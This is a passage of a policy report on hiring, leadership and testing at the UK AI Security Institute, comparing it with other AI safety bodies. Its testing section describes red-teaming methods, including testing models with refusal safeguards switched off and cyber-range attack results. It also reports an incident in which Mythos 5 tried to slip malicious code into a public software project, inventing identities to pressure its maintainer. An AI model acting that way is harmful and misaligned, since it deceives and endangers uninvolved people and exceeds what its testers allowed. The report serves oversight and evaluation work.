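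Special pay rules can take years to set up. In December 2014 the US Congress authorised the Department of Homeland Security to hire cybersecurity specialists outside the normal federal grades, but the department didn't launch its Cybersecurity Talent Management System until November 2021. The system tests applicants' skills instead of counting their years of service, and most salaries can go as high as the Vice President's. That is more than the UK institute offers, but such a delay would have severely hampered a body testing AI models. The UK institute got its exemptions much sooner because the Commission could grant them under an existing law, without designing a new personnel system.

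The EU AI Office has hired technology specialists as contract agents, who work for the Commission on temporary terms. EU staff rules limit such contracts to six years in total, three times the length of the UK institute's usual appointments. The rules also normally require citizenship of a member state, which excludes most researchers from Britain and the United States, where many of the leading AI companies' laboratories are. The longer contracts give researchers more time to learn the job, but the citizenship rule leaves the office with fewer people to choose from, which may be one reason for the hiring struggles that Transformer described.

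### Keeping researchers

Some of the UK institute's staff call their time there a "tour of duty", a fixed period in government before a return to industry or academia. Its contracts encourage this. The 2024 advertisement for a software engineer offered 18 to 24 months, and all 15 appointments on the 2025 list will end during 2027 unless the institute extends them. Two years is close to the time political appointees had spent in post in Lewis's study, and much shorter than the career managers' average.

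A department needs the Civil Service Commission's permission to keep someone on a temporary appointment for more than two years, and the Commission usually gives it. In 2024–25, it approved in full 216 of 233 requests for longer appointments at lower grades. At or above pay band 2, it approved 41 of 49 extensions in full and refused two. These figures cover all of government, and most of the higher-level extensions were for secondees, but the two-year limit probably rarely forces out a researcher whom the institute wants to keep. It does give the researcher a natural moment to look at other offers.

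Short stays would require a lot of recruiting. If all of the institute's 100 or so technical staff left after two years, it would have to replace about 50 a year to stay the same size. With an average stay of four years, it would have to replace about 25. Some turnover is useful because new researchers bring recent knowledge of how companies build models, and that knowledge soon goes out of date. But people who leave take their knowledge of government and past tests with them. Software and written methods preserve some of their work, but their successors have to rebuild the working relationships.

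Several senior researchers have left AISI. *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), by the British technology trade association techUK, noted that the institute had lost Rumman Chowdhury only three months after its launch. By 2026, AISI's careers page described Geoffrey Irving, once chief scientist, and Yarin Gal, once research director, as former staff. In October 2026, AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* invited expressions of interest in the research director's job. These few departures do not establish a high rate of turnover, but the institute's advertisement for a pay and reward lead described pay and retention as top priorities for its two most senior people.

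Staff may also leave for reasons other than pay. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that several of the institute's staff had taken leave because of mental strain, according to a Korean account of the story, *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026). People who take a large pay cut because they fear what AI might do then spend their working days looking for evidence of it. That fear may also wear them out, and a higher allowance would not fix that.

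Unequal pay could drive out officials too. The institute's research teams typically include policy specialists who work alongside engineers and scientists on very different salaries. The advertisements show how large the pay gap is, but not whether officials resent it. An official who objects can usually transfer to another department, where nobody at a similar grade receives a technical allowance. The institute would then lose someone who knows how to get a finding in front of a minister, and it has no special allowance to persuade that person to stay.

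### The case for the ordinary rules

The UK institute's exemptions from open competition allow it to fill a post without advertising it to everyone who might be qualified. Its recruiters approach people at AI companies and maintain a presence at conferences and in what the deputy director's advertisement called "the AI safety community". This is an efficient way to find rare skills, but it favours people whom the institute's staff already know, many of whom will share the staff's view of the risks. A public advertisement with published criteria is more likely to reach a good engineer who has never been to such a conference, or who thinks the dangers are exaggerated.

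The rules also make it harder for ministers to give jobs to their friends, since an exemption for hiring scarce researchers could also be used to hire political allies. After several appointments attracted attention in the summer of 2024, the Commission reviewed the appointments departments had made on their own authority in July and August. It was largely satisfied, but found that departments had not always fully justified an appointment or its length. Around the same time, DSIT's *Response* to questions about its own exemptions explained that many had gone to technical staff at the institute. The explanation was reasonable, but the department would not have needed it if it had hired those staff through open competition. The Commission's later audits found 99 serious breaches of the recruitment rules across government in 2024–25. Common examples included high salaries paid without approval.

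Career officials also provide continuity. They stay when governments change, and since the UK institute opened they have worked under several prime ministers and seen it move from one department to another. A body whose experts are all on two-year contracts may have nobody who remembers why it made an agreement with a company or what went wrong in an earlier test.

Ordinary competition also has a bias, towards people already in government. Existing civil servants won 74% of the senior competitions that commissioners chaired in 2024–25, and 7% of those competitions found nobody suitable. A process with those results would probably not have hired a hundred AI specialists in three years. Exemptions are easiest to defend for jobs like head of alignment, which few people anywhere are qualified to do, but less so for a chief information security officer, since many public bodies already employ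 one.

The institute can sometimes offer high pay through an open competition. Its workstream leads could earn £135,000 in posts that it advertised publicly, with published criteria and a right of complaint to the Commission. This narrowed the range of nationalities it could hire and most likely meant a slower start. The Commission can also approve a merit-based process for making temporary staff permanent if they prove their worth, and it considered 39 such cases across government in 2024–25. A researcher who came for two years could then stay much longer if the pay was still acceptable to them.

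## Dividing leadership between a research head and an official

The head of a government AI safety body has to judge test results and work with ministers. A government can put a researcher in charge with officials in support, put an official in charge with a chief scientist as adviser, or appoint one of each as equals. The choice matters most when the researcher and the official disagree about what to study, what to publish or whether to warn a minister.

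### Who decides in a disagreement

Suppose testers find on a Thursday that an unreleased model gives useful help with growing a dangerous virus, and the company plans to release the model on Monday. The research head wants to warn ministers on Thursday and publish the result soon afterwards. The official objects that the team has run the test only once, and that the company, which has no legal duty to share its models, might stop sharing them.

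If a researcher runs the body, the warning goes out on Thursday, before the team repeats the test on Friday. Ministers have in effect delegated the decision to the researcher, as in Dessein's model, which works well if the researcher has roughly the same goals as they do and is usually right. If the second test doesn't reproduce the result, the body has alarmed ministers and annoyed a company for nothing. The researcher also has to deal with budgets, staff complaints and parliamentary committees, which leaves less time for science.

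An official in charge would hear the chief scientist's case and then decide whether to wait for the second test. Ministers might never learn that the chief scientist disagreed. Giving the chief scientist a direct route to ministers prevents this, but makes it harder for the official to run the organisation. An official heads the EU AI Office's safety unit, and the office has a separate post for a lead scientific adviser. The US center also started with an official in charge. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House, and Paul Christiano led its work on AI safety.

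When a research head and an official lead a body as equals, neither can overrule the other. If both must agree to publish, each has a veto, and a research head who expects a veto may tone down a finding in advance. Either head can still give a warning alone, and a minister who hears two conflicting accounts at least learns that the finding is in dispute. Someone above the two heads must then settle the dispute, which in a government department is normally a senior official or a minister.

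| Dispute | Researcher in charge | Official in charge | Two equal heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities | Researcher, within ministers' limits | Official, on the chief scientist's advice | Research head if the job description is clear; otherwise their superior |
| Publication | Researcher, subject to secrecy rules and agreements with companies | Official | Both together, or their superior |
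| Warning to ministers | Researcher | Official, unless the chief scientist has direct access | Either of them, if both have access |

### The UK institute's first leaders

The UK institute began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor and entrepreneur, not a researcher or career official. He agreed to sell shares in AI companies when he took the post. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Emran Mian, then a director general in DSIT, told MPs that Hogarth had come in to build up the government's ability to test models. Much of Hogarth's value lay in persuading others to help. He formed an advisory board that included the prominent AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

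The taskforce's first deadline was a diplomatic event, the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where it presented early findings. Mian acknowledged that much of this work had not been peer reviewed, and said the researchers recognised this too. An academic laboratory would probably have waited, but the government would then have had less of its own evidence to show the other countries.

The AI Safety Institute's first director, Oliver Ilott, had led the domestic affairs team in the Prime Minister's private office and before that had worked on Brexit and the response to Covid, according to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI as Chief Technology Officer in October 2023, BusinessCloud reported. The institute announced Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as research director in a progress report.

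In March 2025 the AI Security Institute's *AISI Team* page listed three research directors, Irving, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield. None had a title that put him above the other two, so disputes between research teams probably went to Leung or Ilott. Leung and Ilott had also jointly signed *Our First Year*, the institute's review of its work up to late 2024. The institute therefore had something like a pair of leaders before it advertised for such a pair, although Leung's background was in AI governance.

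Irving later became Chief Scientist, and his account of the job shows that it was largely advisory. At first he spent about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, he wrote in *Reflections on AISI*, he spent 80% of it on broader questions, divided among most of the institute's research teams. He also joined policy discussions with lawyers and civil servants. Meanwhile Nate Burnikell, a career civil servant, was deputy director of the Research Unit, where he set research strategy and led the testing teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Burnikell therefore managed many of the researchers whom Irving, the institute's best-known scientist, advised.

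The arrangement gave ministers some protection against a chief scientist whose aims differed from theirs. According to Reed's summary of an August 2026 interview with Irving, he believes that governments should already have slowed the race towards superintelligence, and that the next best time is now. No British government adopted that policy while he worked in government. This kind of difference is known as bias in the delegation models, and it may have been fairly large, though it doesn't make his scientific judgment wrong.

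In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, made Leung his adviser on AI, while she remained Chief Technology Officer. If she and the director had disagreed about a warning, she could have raised it with the Prime Minister directly, whereas the director would normally have had to go through DSIT. But Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* noted that the institute was no longer her sole focus, while it was also changing directors.

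Ilott had just been promoted to interim director general for AI at DSIT, where his responsibilities included the institute. Adam Beaumont replaced him as interim director in September 2025, and the institute confirmed the change in October after Transformer asked about it. Beaumont had been GCHQ's Chief AI Officer. He had also led an AI research laboratory and handled crises during major terrorist incidents, according to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*. He was a career official who had worked in government since 2007, but he had more technical experience than Ilott.

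Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, interpreted Beaumont's appointment as a further step towards security and defence and away from safety. Transformer thought it would strengthen links with the intelligence agencies. The appointment fits this change of direction but cannot have caused it, because ministers had already renamed the institute and narrowed its stated focus in February 2025, seven months before he arrived.

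In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page still listed Hogarth as chair, Beaumont as interim director, Leung as Chief Technology Officer, Irving as Chief Scientist and Summerfield as research director. An official had run the institute from the start, working with several senior technical people, one of whom had direct access to the Prime Minister.

### The June 2026 advertisements

That month DSIT advertised for a Director and a Chief Research Officer to run the AI Security Institute. The *Director AISI* advertisement described them as "equal co-leaders", jointly responsible for the institute's strategy, delivery and reputation. The Director would lead on policy, national security and operations, and the Chief Research Officer on scientific direction, technical capability and research impact.

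| | Director | Chief Research Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | £100,000 to £162,500 | £230,000 to £240,000 |
| Expected minimum stay | 3 years | 1 year |
| Knowledge of AI | Strong understanding, or proof of being able to learn quickly | Significant body of original research on frontier AI |
| Experience of advising ministers | Required, or equivalent | Not required |
| Nationality | Standard civil service rules | Wide range, through a special appointment route |
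| Security vetting | Security Check | Baseline check, plus whatever the role requires |

The pay difference reflects what researchers can earn elsewhere. The lowest salary for the Chief Research Officer was £67,500 above the highest for the Director, and 59% above the limit for the institute's other technical staff. The government would also pay pension contributions of £66,631 a year, based on the whole salary, instead of treating much of the salary as an allowance.

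Other terms favoured the Director. The expected stays were not binding, but if both leaders stayed only the minimum, the Director would work with three Chief Research Officers in turn. Each newcomer would need time to learn how the government works, while the Director would remember why the institute had made earlier decisions. The Director also had to pass a Security Check, and a researcher newly arrived from California would probably not qualify for one at first. The two leaders could then have held equal rank while only the Director could read the intelligence on which a dispute depended.

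Control of operations probably matters more than either of these. The institute's deputy director for talent and operations runs recruitment and finance, and would presumably report to the Director. A Chief Research Officer would control the scientific plan, but to hire ten more biologists would need the Director's staff to find the money and make the offers.

Some of the duties overlapped. Both leaders were to give ministers "clear, timely and authoritative" advice, and both were to deal with AI companies and foreign governments. The Director was supposed to work with the Chief Research Officer to make sure this advice had a sound technical basis. In the virus test example, either leader could therefore have claimed the right to brief a minister on Thursday. The overlap might have been useful because it gave ministers two ways to hear about a serious finding, but it also made conflicting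 briefings more likely.

Responsibility for research priorities was clearer, at least on paper. The AI Security Institute gave the Chief Research Officer ownership of its technical vision and of "high stakes decisions about technical focus areas", but the Director led on national security. If the intelligence agencies had wanted more testing of cyberattacks and the Chief Research Officer had preferred work on alignment, both leaders would have had a good claim to decide. Neither job advertisement gave anyone the decision to publish.

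DSIT also did not say who would settle a deadlock. The obvious person was Ilott, whom it named as the contact for both vacancies and who was responsible for the institute as director general. The two leaders would have been equals, but both would have ranked below Ilott, a career official who had once held one of their jobs. Shared leadership of this kind would have pushed the hardest disputes up to the civil service, where an adviser's scientific standing carries less weight.

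The argument for two heads is that a single leader might have been weak at half the job. A researcher of the required standing would rarely have run a public body of 200 people, and an official who had run one would rarely have published research on frontier AI. The research post was also easier to fill because it came with lower expectations about government experience, nationality and length of stay. Two leaders who trusted each other might rarely have needed a superior to intervene, but the arrangement depended more than usual on the particular people and on the government finding both of them.

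### What happened after the advertisements

A month after the advertisements, Burnham's government broke up DSIT. In August 2026 Henry de Zoete became the institute's director, Nate Burnikell became Chief Strategy Officer and Beaumont returned to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. Ilott also moved that month to lead an AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported.

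De Zoete had helped found the institute as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI in 2023 and 2024, and was a lead British negotiator for the AI summit in Seoul. He also co-founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy suppliers, and has invested in more than a hundred start-ups. His official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, lists fellowships at Oxford but no research on AI. This background fits the advertisement for a Director, which called for political judgment and contacts and allowed for someone who could learn the technical side.

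De Zoete is an unusual official. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that he had been a special adviser to a Conservative education secretary and digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the EU. He joined DSIT only in March 2026, as a part-time adviser. He would look more like a political appointee than a career manager in Lewis's study of American programmes. But the poor results that Gallo and Lewis found came from people whom presidents had picked from their own campaigns or parties, whereas de Zoete was appointed by a Labour government. He also knew the institute's history better than most outsiders would.

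Burnikell had been head of safety in the original taskforce and had since held several leadership posts at the institute. He had long experience in one organisation, which helped career managers in Lewis's data, and he had led research teams. He entered government through an internship and a graduate training scheme, and his biography lists no research of his own.

Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September "due to personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office, and did not publicly report a quarrel with either man. She became the institute's Vice-Chair and security adviser to Ilott's taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. The government promised a new adviser on AI for the Prime Minister but did not mention a new Chief Technology Officer. Irving had also left by then, so the institute had lost two of its most senior technical figures within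 a few months.

It is unclear whether anyone became Chief Research Officer. Neither UKTN's report on the August appointments nor the September announcement about Leung mentioned one. The institute may have chosen someone who had yet to start, since its advertisement warned that appointing a foreign researcher could take longer. It may have failed to find anyone, or dropped the post during the reorganisation. In October it was still inviting expressions of interest in the more junior job of research director, which suggests that it was short of senior scientists.

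| | Director | Senior technical leaders |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Oliver Ilott | Leung as Chief Technology Officer; Gal, Irving and Summerfield as research directors |
| June 2026 | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Leung as Chief Technology Officer; Irving as Chief Scientist; Summerfield as research director |
| November 2026 | Henry de Zoete | No Chief Research Officer or new Chief Technology Officer announced |

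At the end of November the institute warned the Prime Minister in writing about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. It described the signatories, de Zoete and Burnikell, as its "Directors", which may mean that Burnikell had become joint head, but "director" is also a civil service grade, and his biography still listed him as Chief Strategy Officer. Neither signatory of the technical warning was a researcher. Researchers may well have written much of it, but nobody outside the institute can tell whether they would have preferred stronger or weaker wording.

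The letter also shows that the Prime Minister controls publication when the subject is important enough. Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that he had received it the day before and would make it public that afternoon (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). His office published it the same day. An institute led by officials therefore got a warning to the Prime Minister, and the public saw it within about a day. But the Prime Minister wanted to start a public discussion of the subject, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen to a warning that embarrassed him.

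### The nuclear regulator's two posts

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses and inspects nuclear sites, has tried both combined and separate leadership. When it started in 2011, as an agency of the Health and Safety Executive, Mike Weightman was both its executive head and the chief nuclear inspector. By the time it became an independent public body in April 2014, different people held the two posts. From 2016 to 2021 the chief executive was Adriènne Kelbie, who had previously run the government service that checks criminal records. Mark Foy, who had risen through the regulator's inspection staff, was chief nuclear inspector for most of that time and took on both jobs in 2021.

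The nuclear regulator divided the two roles more clearly than the UK institute's advertisements did. The chief nuclear inspector was responsible for regulatory decisions, such as whether to license a reactor, and the chief executive ran the organisation. A chief executive with no nuclear background could do that job without judging whether a reactor was safe. The UK institute makes no licensing decisions. It mainly produces advice that is partly science and partly policy, so its two leaders would have had much more to disagree about.

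The merger came as Kelbie left, when the regulator already had a chief inspector who could do both jobs, so it is weak evidence that separate posts had failed. It does show that a technical specialist can rise to lead a public body from within government. Foy worked at the regulator for years before he led it, whereas the UK institute expected its Chief Research Officer to stay for as little as one year. Few AI researchers have yet spent long enough in government to follow the same path, and the institute's usual two-year contracts make it hard for them to start.

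## What researchers let a government body test and publish

By November 2026 officials held the top posts at the UK institute, but its tests still depended on the roughly one hundred technical staff under them. A pre-deployment test begins when the institute agrees terms with a company and usually ends with a report. Government-employed researchers must do some of the steps, but contractors can do others.

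### From access to report

Companies share their models voluntarily, so testing starts with a negotiation. Officials and lawyers can draft the agreement, but they need researchers to tell them what to ask for. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* listed the essentials in 2024. Testers want a "helpful only" version of the model, one not trained to refuse dangerous requests, because refusals hide what the model can do. They need to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further on particular tasks, and talk to the company's own testers. They also want a guarantee that the company will not log their questions, because it could train its next model on them and make the test worthless.

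Researchers then work out how a model could contribute to serious harm and design tasks that measure the skills involved. This can require secret information about criminals or hostile states, so it is hard to outsource. It is easier to hire a firm to build the tasks. The institute used to adapt public hacking puzzles, but Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that they were unrealistic and barely represented defenders watching for intruders. It now also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from the security firm SpecterOps, quotes the institute thanking the firm for designing and building some of them. In November 2024 AISI also offered a bounty to outsiders who devised new tests.

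The institute writes and approves its experiments and a draft report, including the kinds of claim it expects to make, before the model arrives. This leaves staff with less to do when a release is days away, and less freedom to pick a convenient analysis after seeing the results.

Testing starts with automated tasks, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If the results are surprising or worrying, staff spend another week or two trying new approaches by hand. The most intensive tests take several weeks. AISI described this sequence as an ideal, and the time available can be much shorter. According to Constantin (2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026.

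The hardest part of testing a model is getting it to perform as well as it can. Testers try different instructions, give the model software tools and sometimes train it further. If they do this badly, their report will understate the danger, and an official who reads it probably won't notice.

A score also means little until testers know how people do on the same task. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, specialists with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on open-ended questions in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025 the best models had beaten the biology score by about 60%. In another study, people without scientific training tried to write instructions for a virology procedure. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable version, compared with those who had only the internet. A government can pay the participants, but a researcher has to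 decide who they should be, how long they get and what they may look up. The comparison is less solid for the institute's 32-step network attack, because the 20 hours a skilled person would need is the institute's own estimate.

If testers find a weakness, they tell the developer. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of such work with OpenAI, the UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The US center found two in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session under certain conditions, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Fixing weaknesses that quickly requires people who can answer an engineer's questions directly.

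Testers must also tell the rest of government what a result means and how sure they are of it. The natural audience for cyber tests is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on defence against hacking. The NCSC has its own specialists, but ministers need more help from officials to understand the results.

Publication is the last step, and the institute leaves out details that would help someone misuse a model. It published its results on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, but testing may have begun before the announcement.

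| Step | Needs in-house researchers | Others can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing terms | Specifying the access required | Negotiation and drafting |
| Building tasks | Choosing risks, approving designs | Construction by contractors, review by other agencies |
| Running the model | Drawing out its best performance | Computing and software |
| Comparing with people | Designing a fair comparison | Paid experts and volunteers |
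| Telling the developer | Explaining and reproducing the weakness | Formal correspondence |
| Briefing government | Explaining the result and its uncertainty | Choice of audience and possible responses |
| Publishing | Stating what the test can support | Security clearance, editing, outside review |

A government could buy a complete test from a private evaluator instead, but it would still need a few people who could tell a good test from a bad one.

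### The UK institute's cyber tests

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The simulated company had no staff or software defending it, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

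OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on shorter expert-level tasks, while Mythos averaged 68.6%. The gap is too small to mean much. The institute's April report gave Mythos a higher score on expert-level tasks, 73%, probably because it used a different set of tasks.

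*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by May a newer version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Each version had only ten attempts, so chance could easily explain the rise from three successes to six. But the newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

| Cyber range | Simulated target | Results |
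|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview 3 of 10; GPT-5.5 2 of 10; newer Mythos 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Newer Mythos 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Better defended company network | GPT-5.6 Sol none; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12 |

The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy with SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path for the model to find, and it used many of the defences that experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models still solved it in every completed run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the public could not expect the same help.

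GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so all 12 runs probably cost about $2,000. The five months of skilled work were the expensive part, and the range lasted for only one round of testing. Constantin reported that Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The institute had argued in 2024 that a good test should show how close a model is to succeeding. The Last Ones did this because testers could count steps. On Zero Energy, models went from never succeeding to always succeeding within one generation, so success rates gave little warning.

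### A test that reached real people

AISI's technical skill did not prevent a serious failure in July 2026. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models, which it had allowed onto the open internet to download tools. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that models acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the 10 runs, about a fifth of its total in the exercise. The institute found no evidence of lasting harm.

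The institute's own choices contributed. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the model to treat the intended route as impossible. Nobody had told the models to leave real people alone. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until 28 July, when the security team's general monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

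A researcher who wants to know the most a model can do has a reason to remove restrictions, so a testing body also needs security staff who can insist on keeping some. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and added closer monitoring and tighter control of internet access, with support from the NCSC. It could resume most testing only around the start of October, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also planned an outside review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator.

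### Software, experiments and grants

Inspect, the institute's free testing software, provides ready-made parts for writing a test, connecting a model to tools and scoring the answers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. That is good evidence of its quality, because organisations with their own engineers could have used something else. The institute released dozens of ready-made tests in November 2024 and more of its software in June 2026.

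AISI reports that by late 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems and found weaknesses in the safeguards of every one it tested. Some safeguards were improving fast. For certain kinds of malicious request, getting past one model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort as getting past those of another model released six months earlier.

Institute staff and academics also ran a study of political persuasion, which Science published in December 2025. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, calls it the institute's first peer-reviewed paper in a top journal. More than 76,000 participants discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect on opinions by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. Model size and tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more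 persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A minister worried about election interference could use this result as a reason to examine how companies train and instruct their models, as well as how large the models are.

The institute's Alignment Project pays outside researchers to work on alignment. It has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams, an average of about £450,000 each. Some of the money comes from partners, including AI companies. Grants can fund professors who would never take a government job, and they aren't bound by civil service pay limits. Officials can handle the payments, but choosing between proposals requires people who know the subject.

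### Institutes built from ministries, universities and laboratories

Other governments have mostly placed their institutes inside existing organisations, which then provided much of the staff or expertise.

| Country | Home | Main source of expertise | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency | Ministries and state research bodies | Guides to testing |
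| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | University researchers | Joint tests in several languages |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | A state laboratory | Research and joint tests |
| Canada | Industry ministry | Academics and the National Research Council | Research grants |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | A network of universities | Research projects, for example on deepfakes |
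| Australia | Industry department | Officials and newly hired specialists | Too new to judge; opened in 2026 |

Each institute's work tends to suit the part of government or organization that houses it. In September 2024 Japan's institute published one guide on what to examine when testing an AI system and another on how to red team one. A body close to ministries can write such guides without access to unreleased models, and companies that the government never tests can use them. But a minister cannot learn from a guide whether next month's model is dangerous. Canada's institute is a partner in the Alignment Project and sends much of its money to academics. Funding academics supports good research but leaves the government with fewer experts to call in an emergency.

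Singapore's institute has taken a leading part in joint tests with other countries. In one exercise, it led work on whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, would leak sensitive information or assist fraud. The UK institute led a separate part on cybersecurity. The Singapore-led part tested two models in nine languages, which a British team working only in English could not have done alone, however large its budget. It also examined how well models could judge the behaviour of other models. The participants cared more about improving the method than about ranking the models.

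The joint tests grew out of an international network that now has ten members, including every country in the table except India. The network completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Money explains part of the difference between these bodies and the UK institute. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of the UK institute's £60 million a year. A five-month project like Zero Energy would take up a large part of such a budget. But the US center has only $10 million a year and still found the weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. It had technical staff, was part of a measurement agency and had an agreement with a company in its own country.

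What an institute can test also depends on its access to models. The New York Times reported that the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. A smaller institute without such access can still download open-weight models, which companies release for anyone to run. AISI found that two recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute with enough skilled people could therefore study dangerous abilities without anyone's permission, though some months late. Smaller institutes are better known for guides, grants and joint exercises, which suggests that a shortage of staff or money also limits their testing, although some of their governments may have wanted guides more than tests.

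The effects of staff and access are hard to separate, because companies have more reason to share a model with testers who will find something useful, and good testers prefer to work where they will see the newest models. But skill does not guarantee access. In 2026, the UK institute lost access to new American models for 17 days.

### Criticisms of the testing work

The UK institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models, The New York Times reported. They can still measure what a model does, but they are less able to explain why it misbehaves or predict how the next one will behave. But the institute says Anthropic and OpenAI have given it details of their safeguards and tools that they do not make public.

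This criticism has become stronger as companies use powerful models internally before release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that risks were emerging earlier, during development. A test just before release may come too late to catch them. The institute proposed to develop better practices with the companies and said it was not seeking to mandate requirements. Hiring more researchers would help the institute make good use of earlier access, but only a company or a new law can grant that access.

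Secrecy is another complaint. When Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* appeared, the institute had published performance tests of only two models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has published more since, but still far fewer individual results than the number of systems it has studied. There are good reasons to withhold a dangerous task or a company's confidential design, but the same secrecy prevents outside scientists from checking whether the institute's tests are any good. To its credit, the institute described its own mistakes in detail in its incident report. However, a body's researchers cannot guarantee openness. The US center stopped publishing its safety reports even though testing was still part of its job.

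Private and nonprofit evaluators also test many of the same models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, found a sharp increase in hacking ability, as the UK institute did. But Irregular concluded that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while in the institute's tests it defeated a fairly well defended network, Zero Energy, in all 11 attempts. The results may be compatible, because Zero Energy did not include every possible defence. A government that had only one of the two reports might have been too relaxed or too alarmed, so some duplication is worth paying for. Duplication is harder to justify when the institute repeats a test that needs no secret information and another evaluator has already done it well.

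Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned the institute against overstretching its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder. The worry is that researchers may choose subjects that interest them and their colleagues over those that ministers need. The obvious cases to examine are the persuasion study, which a university could have run, and the Alignment Project, which a research council could have managed. Both still have practical uses, because persuasion bears on elections and a government that only measures dangers will eventually need ways to reduce them. The institute says it chooses subjects by the scale of possible harm and by what government can add. Government can add more to work on cyberattacks, where the institute can draw on the NCSC, than to a survey experiment.

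## Turning findings into advice, agreements and enforceable rules

When researchers at the UK institute finish a test, officials decide who should hear the result and what to ask them to do. The institute cannot order a company to change a model, so its officials work mostly by persuasion. They brief ministers, negotiate with developers and foreign governments, and answer to Parliament. Officials at the EU AI Office can also demand information and impose fines, and they must be ready to defend those decisions in court.

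### Briefing ministers

In April 2026 the institute published its results on Anthropic's Mythos, including a success rate on a 32-step test that would mean little to the owner of a building firm. That month two ministers described the danger in terms such a reader could use in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that new AI models could increasingly do the same work.

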